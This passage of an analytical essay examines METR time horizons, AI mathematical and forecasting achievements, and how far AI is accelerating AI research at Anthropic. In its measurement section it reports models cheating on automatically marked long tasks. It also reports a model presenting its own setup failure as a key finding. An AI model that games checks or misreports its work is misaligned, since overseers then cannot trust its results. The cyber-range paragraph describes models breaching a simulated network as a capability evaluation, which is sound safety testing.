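A METR note on the measure's limits (2026), by one of the original paper's main authors, responds to such complaints. The task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so fairly large errors hardly change the slope of the line. If all the long tasks took half as long as METR thinks, the 50% dates above would slip by only about one doubling time. This is a good defence of the seven-month doubling trend since 2019, but a weaker one of the recent speed-up, which depends heavily on the long tasks. The note credits Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, with pointing this out.

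The choice of people METR timed may matter more than the errors in timing them. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that they were a very small and biased sample, drawn from the researchers' own peers. They were also unfamiliar with the code. When Kwa and colleagues tested real problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix them than the people who maintained it. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor 12 hours would take a maintainer between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours. METR advises thinking of a horizon as the work of a new hire or a freelancer, which is far from the work of the best humans.

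People also failed often, succeeding in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks in the original study. METR leaves out the failures because people often gave up for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* includes them and defines the horizon as the task length at which people start to succeed more often than the model. With METR's data, this gives Claude Opus 4.5 an absurd horizon of 444 billion minutes, which drops to 36 minutes if better-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks. The result depends so heavily on that assumption that it is useless as a measurement, but it shows that METR badly needs better data on people.

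Even if the human times were perfectly measured, tasks that take people longer wouldn't always be harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 started at about four minutes in 2023, so some of the rapid growth since then probably came from passing through this easier range. That can't explain all of the growth, because the horizon also rose from 1 hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours with Opus 4.6, doubling every 97 days. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend.

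The same finding limits a method proposed in *BRIDGE* (2026) for predicting human times on new benchmarks without hiring anyone. The method estimates how hard tasks are from models' results, then calibrates that scale against known human times. Where difficulty barely changes with human time, a difficulty score can't be used to distinguish a 5-minute task from a 25-minute one.

### Tidy tasks, cheating and other kinds of work

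METR's tasks have clear instructions, are marked automatically and involve no other people, so they are less messy than real work. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the model is working, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. In later work, METR found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test does.

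However, models improved about as quickly on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half. If that continues, messiness will delay the forecast dates but not stop the trend. A computer could score even the messier tasks, so the finding may not extend to work such as managing a project or advising a client.

Automatic marking also makes it easier for models to cheat. Metavert reports that METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. METR counts detected cheating as failure, which removes much of this inflation but can also make a model look weaker than it is, since a model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly. Undetected cheating makes a model look stronger than it is.

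Software may also be unrepresentative. METR's follow-up work found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so if computer use improves at the same rate as software, it lags by about two to four years. This is a serious delay for a forecast that AI will be better at everything, because the forecast comes true only when AI is better in the slowest field. METR has found roughly exponential growth in other fields too, so equal rates are plausible, but nobody has tested that assumption on anything like the full range of intellectual work.

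Time may not be the right measure of difficulty for every kind of task. When OpenAI tested models on freelance programming jobs with real prices, a job's price didn't correlate with the models' success rate. Price should be a decent proxy for the hours a job takes, and METR says in a note that it has no explanation for the result.

### What length of task would equal an expert

A 50% success rate is too low for much professional work. METR's limitations note says that some jobs are worth handing to AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly when mistakes have serious consequences and are hard to spot. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty, and METR has only 228 tasks in total.

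A model with a three-year horizon might be able to do a three-year project alone, or it might need regular feedback from a manager. METR's data can't show which, because none of its tasks involves going back and forth with a person.

There is a good argument that an AI able to do everything skilled people can do would need an infinite horizon. Skilled people can keep working on a problem for as long as it takes, so there would be no task length at which the AI fell behind them. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so the horizon would eventually have to grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last.

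Small changes in that assumption have enormous effects. If the next doubling takes 131 days and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

131 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 131/(1 − 0.9) = 1,310 days.

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite in September 2029, counting from February 2026. If each takes only 5% less time, the doublings take 2,620 days in total and the date moves to 2033. Nobody has enough data to tell whether the reduction is 5% or 10%. According to METR's note, changing a parameter of this kind in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

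Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*. Ability can be said to grow exponentially only if it is measured on a scale where each unit always represents the same improvement, as a degree Celsius always represents the same rise in temperature. No such scale exists for ability. The same models improve exponentially when measured by their time horizons in hours, but nearly linearly when measured in ECI points. Lewis is right that the exponential trend reflects the unit as much as the models. For planning, though, the shape of the trend matters less than when AI can do a particular job, and hours have at least some relation to jobs.

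### Exponential or S-curve

An S-curve can be hard to distinguish from an exponential until it is about halfway to its ceiling. Suppose the horizon follows a logistic curve. When it has reached a fraction f of its ceiling, the exponential that matched its early growth is higher by a factor of 1/(1 − f). At a tenth of the ceiling, the two differ by only 11%. They differ by a factor of two, which is roughly the usual error on a single model's horizon, only at half the ceiling. That is the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up, and from there the horizon can at most double. A trend based on many models can reveal the bend somewhat sooner, but not early enough to help much with planning several years ahead.

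In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth had already begun to slow. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also fitted an S-curve, but their inflection point was far in the future. The two fits used largely the same models, so their disagreement suggests that the data aren't enough to locate the ceiling.

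Part of the difference comes from how the curves were fitted. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes, whereas METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon. Predicting 200 seconds for GPT-2 instead of 2 seconds is an error of 3.3 minutes, which counts for less than missing a three-hour horizon by 2%. The early years therefore have almost no effect on the fit, which depends on the last few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the curve only on the data used to fit it, and that comparing its error with that of METR's line isn't fair. They present the curve as a plausible alternative to exponential growth rather than a firm forecast.

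Later data have ruled out that curve. Models released around June 2025 had horizons of 90 to 110 minutes on the old tasks, so an inflection there implies a ceiling of three to four hours. The fit left out a figure METR had already published in December 2025, 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The lower end of Mythos Preview's interval is 8.5 hours, more than twice the ceiling. Switching to the new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but raising the ceiling by the same proportion would still leave it below 6 hours.

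Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which the time horizon is the product of a model's basic ability and a boost from reasoning. Each follows its own S-curve, but the product can look exponential for years because one can keep growing while the other levels off. In their fit, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. Growth would then end unless there was a new breakthrough. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattens afterwards. METR's reliable measurements stop in the spring of 2026, so time horizons can't show which forecast was right.

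Sohl-Dickstein was right that what matters is whether the curve levels off before or after human level. If it levels off at a horizon of ten years, AI could still complete the tasks in most jobs, but if it levels off at a week, researchers would remain in charge of their own projects. METR's graph can't show in time which will happen. If the ceiling were one work year, models' horizons would be only about 8% below the exponential trend when they reached a work month.

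## How AI compares with the best humans so far

METR timed ordinary professionals, so its time horizons don't show how AI compares with the best people in a field. Sohl-Dickstein argues from past tests that AI will overtake the best people. Models soon learned to do each thing that people had measured them failing at, so by his reasoning they should soon learn the rest. He showed that models took about 17 years to reach the human score on benchmarks from 1998, but only about four years on those from 2019.

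The "human score" on such a chart depends on who took the test. On many language benchmarks of that period, it came from crowd workers, so a model that exceeded it had beaten something like an average person. On GPQA-Diamond, it came from PhD students in the relevant field, so a model that exceeded it had beaten most experts, or at least most junior ones. Neither score shows whether a model can outperform the best humans, as Sohl-Dickstein forecasts AI will.

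His example of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, shows how far apart these levels can be. In July 2025 models from two companies reached the gold-medal standard, as did 72 contestants. The models were therefore better than nearly everyone at this kind of maths. But both failed the same one of the six problems, and a few contestants solved them all.

### Mathematics

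Models have become much better at maths since then. FrontierMath consists of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI, with answers that a program can check. According to Todd, the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that its model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part. The problems come from so many branches of maths that probably no single mathematician could do most of them. But a specialist might still be better within one branch, and all the problems already had known answers.

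The First Proof project tests work closer to research. In October 2026 it gave five AI systems ten research problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human help, and thirty experts graded the anonymised answers. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten for $36 in total, and that ProofCouncil, a more elaborate system built around Astra, solved nine for $1,888. The systems were worse at writing up solutions than at finding them. Only four of Astra's solutions cited earlier work adequately, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers got negative average marks.

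AI has also helped to prove results that no human had proved. The nontrivial zeros of the zeta function determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out, and the Riemann hypothesis is that these zeros all lie on a single line. A weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, is only that they lie within a strip around that line, narrower than the strip already known to contain them. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported an AI proof of the weaker version, which human experts had managed to work through.

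On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code within a day. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

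Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so Alpöge and Claude together beat the best unaided humans. How much of the credit belongs to Claude is less clear. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, doubts that current AI could have done it alone. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), he stresses that the work took months of expert guidance.

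OpenAI's release of 377 mathematical results in October is better evidence about AI working alone. Most of them came from a single prompt, according to a summary in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). But a list of successes doesn't show how many problems OpenAI tried, and the solved ones may just have happened to suit AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, points out that this suspicion can't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as a warning sign (quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz, 2026).

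A fixed list of problems is a more systematic way to count AI systems' failures as well as their successes. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 significant problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. AI systems have to prove or disprove them within a fixed budget.

AI is furthest ahead of people in writing proofs that a computer can check. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher did this for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) reports that it took 24 days to do the same for the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Mathlib, the main library of maths in Lean, has just over two million lines, which took hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, years to write.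 The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about eight times as long. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks it is probably longer than all the Lean code that humans have ever written. Nobody has yet explained the proof's ideas in a form that people can read.

### Theoretical computer science

The school method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ operations. Over several decades, researchers lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the true minimum to be 2. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, and in November it added a proof that no method can do better, as Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. AI thus improved on the best human result and showed that a common expert belief was wrong.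 For tables with a million rows, going from 2.37 to 2.25 cuts the operations about fivefold, ignoring constant factors that may make the method useless in practice.

In the same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a problem about minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect all the points of a network with the lowest total weight. Researchers had wanted for decades an algorithm like theirs, which takes time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They verified, simplified and clarified the result. This is stronger evidence than the Riemann proof that AI alone has outperformed the best specialists, though only on one problem.

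### Forecasting, computer security and robots

Forecasting contests allow an unusually direct comparison because people and machines answer the same questions. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20. So AI has caught up with very good forecasters but isn't clearly ahead of them.

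Questions about science may be harder. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built a test from 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026. Given four options, GPT-5.4 picked the approach that had led to a result 79% of the time. But when asked whether a particular advance would happen by a given date, it was right only 49% of the time, about the same as chance. On average, it also expected advances nine and a half months later than they happened.

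The models' scores are worse than they look, because answering "no" every time would have scored 57%. But GPT-5.4 did hardly any better on results that appeared before its training data ended, so many of the questions may depend on details too small for anyone to predict. The main comparison is with chance rather than with scientists, who might also do badly. GPT-5.4 is also several generations behind the current models.

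In computer security, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models compromised a simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, roughly the price of an hour with a security consultant. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test shows a very high level of skill, but not that either model would beat the best human intruders on a defended network.

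AI is much weaker at controlling robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested how well general-purpose models could control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. An average person could probably do better with their own body. This doesn't count against Sohl-Dickstein's claim, which covers only intellectual tasks, but it matters to a scientist whose research depends on skilled work at a lab bench.

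### Work at a research group

Epoch AI tested the models on 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing a graphic, planning a research project and drafting a short article. Its staff judged the results by the standards they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. If a human had submitted any of the results, the staff would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

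Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher would have suspected the set-up first. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's house style but produced a chart with far too much on it, while a human designer made a clean, simple one.

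Newer models also fell short. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The employees are skilled professionals, but few would claim to be the best in the world at making charts. The same company's AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis within about a week of failing to meet this standard for an ordinary office job.

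The writer Ethan Mollick calls this pattern "jagged AGI", and Mowshowitz (2026) uses the phrase in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. AI abilities are uneven mostly in comparison with people's, since the leading models have fairly similar strengths. Lee finds in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra trails Fable 5.1 by only 3 points on an index of software tests, which is less than three months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

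### Why fields with checkable answers moved first

Maths, programming and network intrusion suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check quickly, and with little computing power, whether an attempt has succeeded.

Checking also helps when the model is in use, because the model can be wrong on most attempts and still be useful. Suppose a model finds a valid proof on 1% of its attempts. In 500 attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%, and a proof checker will identify it. Without a checker, the user can't tell which of the 500 attempts are the five or so valid proofs.

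Lean also stops errors from piling up in long pieces of work, because it catches a faulty line and the model can fix it before going on. Without that check, a model that wrote each line of the Riemann proof with a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake would make about 17 mistakes in 17 million lines, and its chance of making none would be about one in 24 million. There is no comparable check for a long contract or a five-year research plan written by a model.

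Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. Marcus thinks they will carry over much less to other fields, because formal checking is straightforward in maths and difficult almost everywhere else. He compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, an amazing feat that led to little else.

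Deep Blue is a poor comparison for GPT-6 Astra because it could only play chess, whereas GPT-6 Astra solved research problems in maths, broke into a network and did about two-thirds of what Epoch AI asks of its staff. Forecasting is also evidence that AI's gains aren't limited to problems with formally provable answers. Nobody can prove a forecast in Lean, but events settle each question within weeks or months, and that was enough for AI to close almost all of a 20-point gap in about a year.

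Marcus's argument is stronger in fields where the answer comes slowly or not at all. A drug trial takes years to show whether a treatment works, and no event will settle whether a historian is right about the causes of a war. In such fields developers must rely on human graders, who are expensive and sometimes wrong, or hope that skills learned from checkable work will carry over. Some clearly do, or models would be useless at most office tasks. But Hong and colleagues found models better at well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that require judgement.

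Progress in such fields will also be harder to see. If a model became the world's best historian, historians would have to argue for a long time to establish that.

### From many hard tasks to all tasks

The most common objection to Sohl-Dickstein's induction is that benchmarks measure what is easy to measure. Hong and colleagues add that designers often pitch a benchmark just beyond what existing models can do, because that makes it useful for tracking progress. A test on which every model scored zero for ten years would attract little attention, so the tests that people remember and plot are disproportionately ones that models were about to pass. Many benchmarks are also unreliable. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, judged three flawed and found too little information to judge the other four.

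A good score may also mean less for a model than for a person. Someone who can answer hard physics questions can usually also notice when an experiment has been set up badly, because people tend to acquire these abilities together. Models acquire them differently, so a model's correct answers don't show that it would notice a bad setup. A listener at MIT had a similar concern. He found models surprisingly good on obscure topics but with gaps in their logic, and he feared that work relying on that logic would produce nothing useful.

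Sohl-Dickstein replied that what matters is whether models can do the tasks people care about, including new ones, and that people already rely on models heavily. Events have strengthened his argument. The gaps didn't stop models from contributing to an extremely long and intricate proof, at least where a checker could catch them. Experts also make errors that AI doesn't. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

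Even so, a mistake like Astra's in the pilot experiment means that somebody competent has to read everything. A model that makes fewer errors than an expert may still need more supervision if its errors are harder to anticipate.

The weakest point in the induction is the step from "many" to "all". Suppose that 50 benchmarks in a row have fallen within a few years, and that we began with no idea how often this happens. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives the chance that the next m will all fall as

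(50 + 1)/(50 + m + 1).

The probability of success is 51/52, or 98%, for the next benchmark alone, about 50% for the next 50 together, and about 9% for the next 500. AI's perfect record therefore makes it very likely to succeed on the next test, but the claim that it will outperform the best humans at every task is still quite unlikely.

The rule is only a rough guide. It treats each task as an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success, but a general improvement in models could bring success on hundreds of tasks at once. That would make the last two figures too low. The rule also assumes that the remaining tasks resemble those already turned into benchmarks, when they are probably harder to check. Sohl-Dickstein is in effect betting that general improvement matters more than this difference.

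He puts the burden of proof on anyone who posits an unmeasurable ability, which is a good answer to people who say that models lack "real understanding" but refuse to say what would count as evidence of it. But most critics don't need to posit such an ability. They can point to abilities that can be measured but take a lot of work to measure, as Epoch AI did when it had its own staff grade the models' work. Someone who claims that AI will be better at every intellectual task also has a burden of proof, because the claim covers a great many tasks that nobody has tested.

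### Why the economy has changed so little

Economic statistics do not yet show a large effect from the use of AI. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, reports that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year before, which is at the low end of its range over the past two years. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, but that comes from spending on AI rather than from using it. Todd also finds no large effect on GDP or employment so far.

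Part of the explanation is that people still use AI for only a small share of their work. According to Todd, 5.7% of work tasks were done with AI's help at the end of 2025. If those tasks take a proportionate share of working time and AI halves that time, output per hour rises by about 2.9%. If AI saves only a quarter of the time, the gain is about 1.4%. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT came out, either gain would be hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations in productivity.

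The most impressive results also have little direct commercial value. Marcus quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn as saying that proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract or work out a corporate tax return. Businesses find current models useful enough that OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, but that equals only about 0.3% of the US economy.

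Hong and colleagues also argue that a result meeting 65% of an employer's requirements can help, but finding and fixing its faults uses up much of the time saved. An employer can hand over the whole task only once the model's work is reliably good enough, so gains in ability below that level have much less economic effect than the gain that reaches it. Fable 5.1 has already reached it on one of Epoch AI's original tasks, making a basic chart. It produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch AI dropped the task from the test and now partly automates that step in its daily work.

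## How far AI is speeding up AI research

AI researchers spend most of their time writing software, running experiments and interpreting the results, and AI now does a good deal of this work. This creates a feedback loop in which AI helps researchers find better training methods, those methods produce a more capable model, and the new model helps more with the next round of research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people at the company wrote code themselves until 2023, then began copying short snippets from chatbots, and since 2025 coding agents have written and edited whole files.

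The shortest forecasts depend on AI speeding up AI research. If METR's time horizons keep doubling at the faster of its two rates, models will succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take people one work year by around the end of 2029. But Lifland and colleagues estimate a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Progress would have to become much faster than the current trend for that to happen, mainly because AI takes over more and more of the research.

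### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research today comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR relies on donations and took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

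METR's central measure is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate includes unreleased Anthropic models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the latest of these raised the estimate from about 1.7.

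The true uncertainty is wider than the interval. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index also assumes a particular curve relating ability to test scores. When scores approach 100%, as they increasingly do on Anthropic's benchmarks, the shape of that curve determines how much extra ability another point represents. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tasks are, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

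When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the earlier scores understated the ability of Anthropic's models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the earlier scores were too low, that explains part of the apparent speed-up.

The same chart could also reflect a single jump, caused by the unusually capable Mythos model, instead of a lasting change of pace. The newer unreleased models are evidence against this because they continue the steeper trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits the data quite well. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them.

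It is harder to say how much of this is due to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. But another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

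The acceleration may have other causes. Epoch AI attributes an earlier, industry-wide acceleration to reasoning models. METR's baseline starts six months before the first reasoning model came out, so some of the speed-up METR measured may be part of that earlier acceleration. Tadepalli argues that growth in research compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. Ruling out training compute as the cause doesn't rule out this explanation, because labs use most of their research compute on experiments.

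### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR listed what it could not describe publicly, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can therefore argue about the index, but they can't check why METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and readers can't check that finding either.

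Anthropic said that the redacted details could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, since a working method for speeding up research would be very useful to a competitor. But readers can miss a lot when details are withheld. In an earlier case, in August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2, and that one of its leading indicators implied 1.97 by METR's calculation. The public statement was accurate, but few readers would have guessed from it that the estimate was so close to 2.

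Anthropic's safety policy calls for further precautions if AI doubles the rate of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's independence also had limits. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future by criticising the redactions. It criticised them anyway, which is a reason to trust the rest of the assessment somewhat more.

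### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates this speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

Effective compute grows 24-fold a year if training compute grows fourfold and algorithmic efficiency sixfold. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one, a 576-fold increase. If training compute still grows only fourfold, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 144-fold. At sixfold a year, that would take ln 144 / ln 6 ≈ 2.8 years, so algorithms must improve about 2.8 times as fast. Cotra gets 2.5 to 3 times, and widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how large the speed-up is and how much of it is due to AI.

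Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.5 × (experiment compute)^0.5.

With no extra chips, doubling this pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. This corresponds to a labour uplift of 4 to 9, meaning that AI multiplies the work a researcher gets done in a given time by that factor.

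That is enough to double the pace at first. But faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster, so each new improvement takes more work than the last. Hiring used to make up for this, but it hasn't sped up to match the faster pace. The uplift from AI therefore has to keep growing to maintain the doubled pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary uplift is about 10, with a lot of uncertainty in both directions.

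An uplift of 10 means that researchers can do in one hour what used to take ten. Cotra compares it to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. That is a bigger gain than a research group would get from hiring nine assistants for every researcher. If researchers do the same mix of tasks as before, the parts that AI can't speed up must have taken less than a tenth of their time. That seems hard to believe of a job that includes meetings, reading and deciding what to try next, although researchers can also change the mix and do more of the tasks that AI speeds up.

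The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. The table below applies the first two steps to METR's estimates, attributing 80% of each speed-up to AI and using the same fourfold and sixfold growth rates. It leaves out the allowance for ideas getting harder.

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up of algorithms due to AI | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 1.9 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
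| 2.9 | 3.7 | 14 |

METR's full range therefore allows for anything from almost no labour uplift to a larger one than Cotra proposes. The assumption of equal importance matters less. With Tadepalli's exponent of 0.55 for labour, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would take about seven times the labour instead of nine.

Cotra says that a naive extrapolation, in which these gains compound, leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reports that the assessment led many people to shorten their timelines.

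### How much faster researchers are

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees voted with emoji on how much faster the company's best internal model made them at their own work. The average was about 12 times, close to Cotra's number. METR treats this as very loose evidence. In an April 2026 survey about Claude Mythos Preview, staff had given a figure of roughly 4, and Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* how the survey question was worded and how long people had spent answering it.

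A randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 gives good reason to doubt such answers. According to METR's profile on 3Blue1Brown, a maths education site, sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real problems in large open-source projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer when they could use it, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39%. Afterwards they believed AI had cut their time by about 20%.

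The AI tools of early 2025 are now badly out of date, so the 19% slowdown is weak evidence of how AI affects programmers today. The programmers' error in judging their own speed is more useful. A job that took 1.19 times as long with AI seemed to them to take 0.8 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. An error of the same proportion would reduce the Anthropic figure from 12 to 8, which is still an enormous uplift, though people voting with emoji may make larger errors.

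METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and a larger pool of programmers, but the results were unreliable. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more and more programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If those programmers gain the most from AI, losing them makes the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. The raw results showed some evidence of a speed-up. From talking to participants, Becker and colleagues think AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year before, but they call their data very weak evidence about how much more.

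Surveys avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI, but they rely on people's own estimates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) found that its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it studied, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

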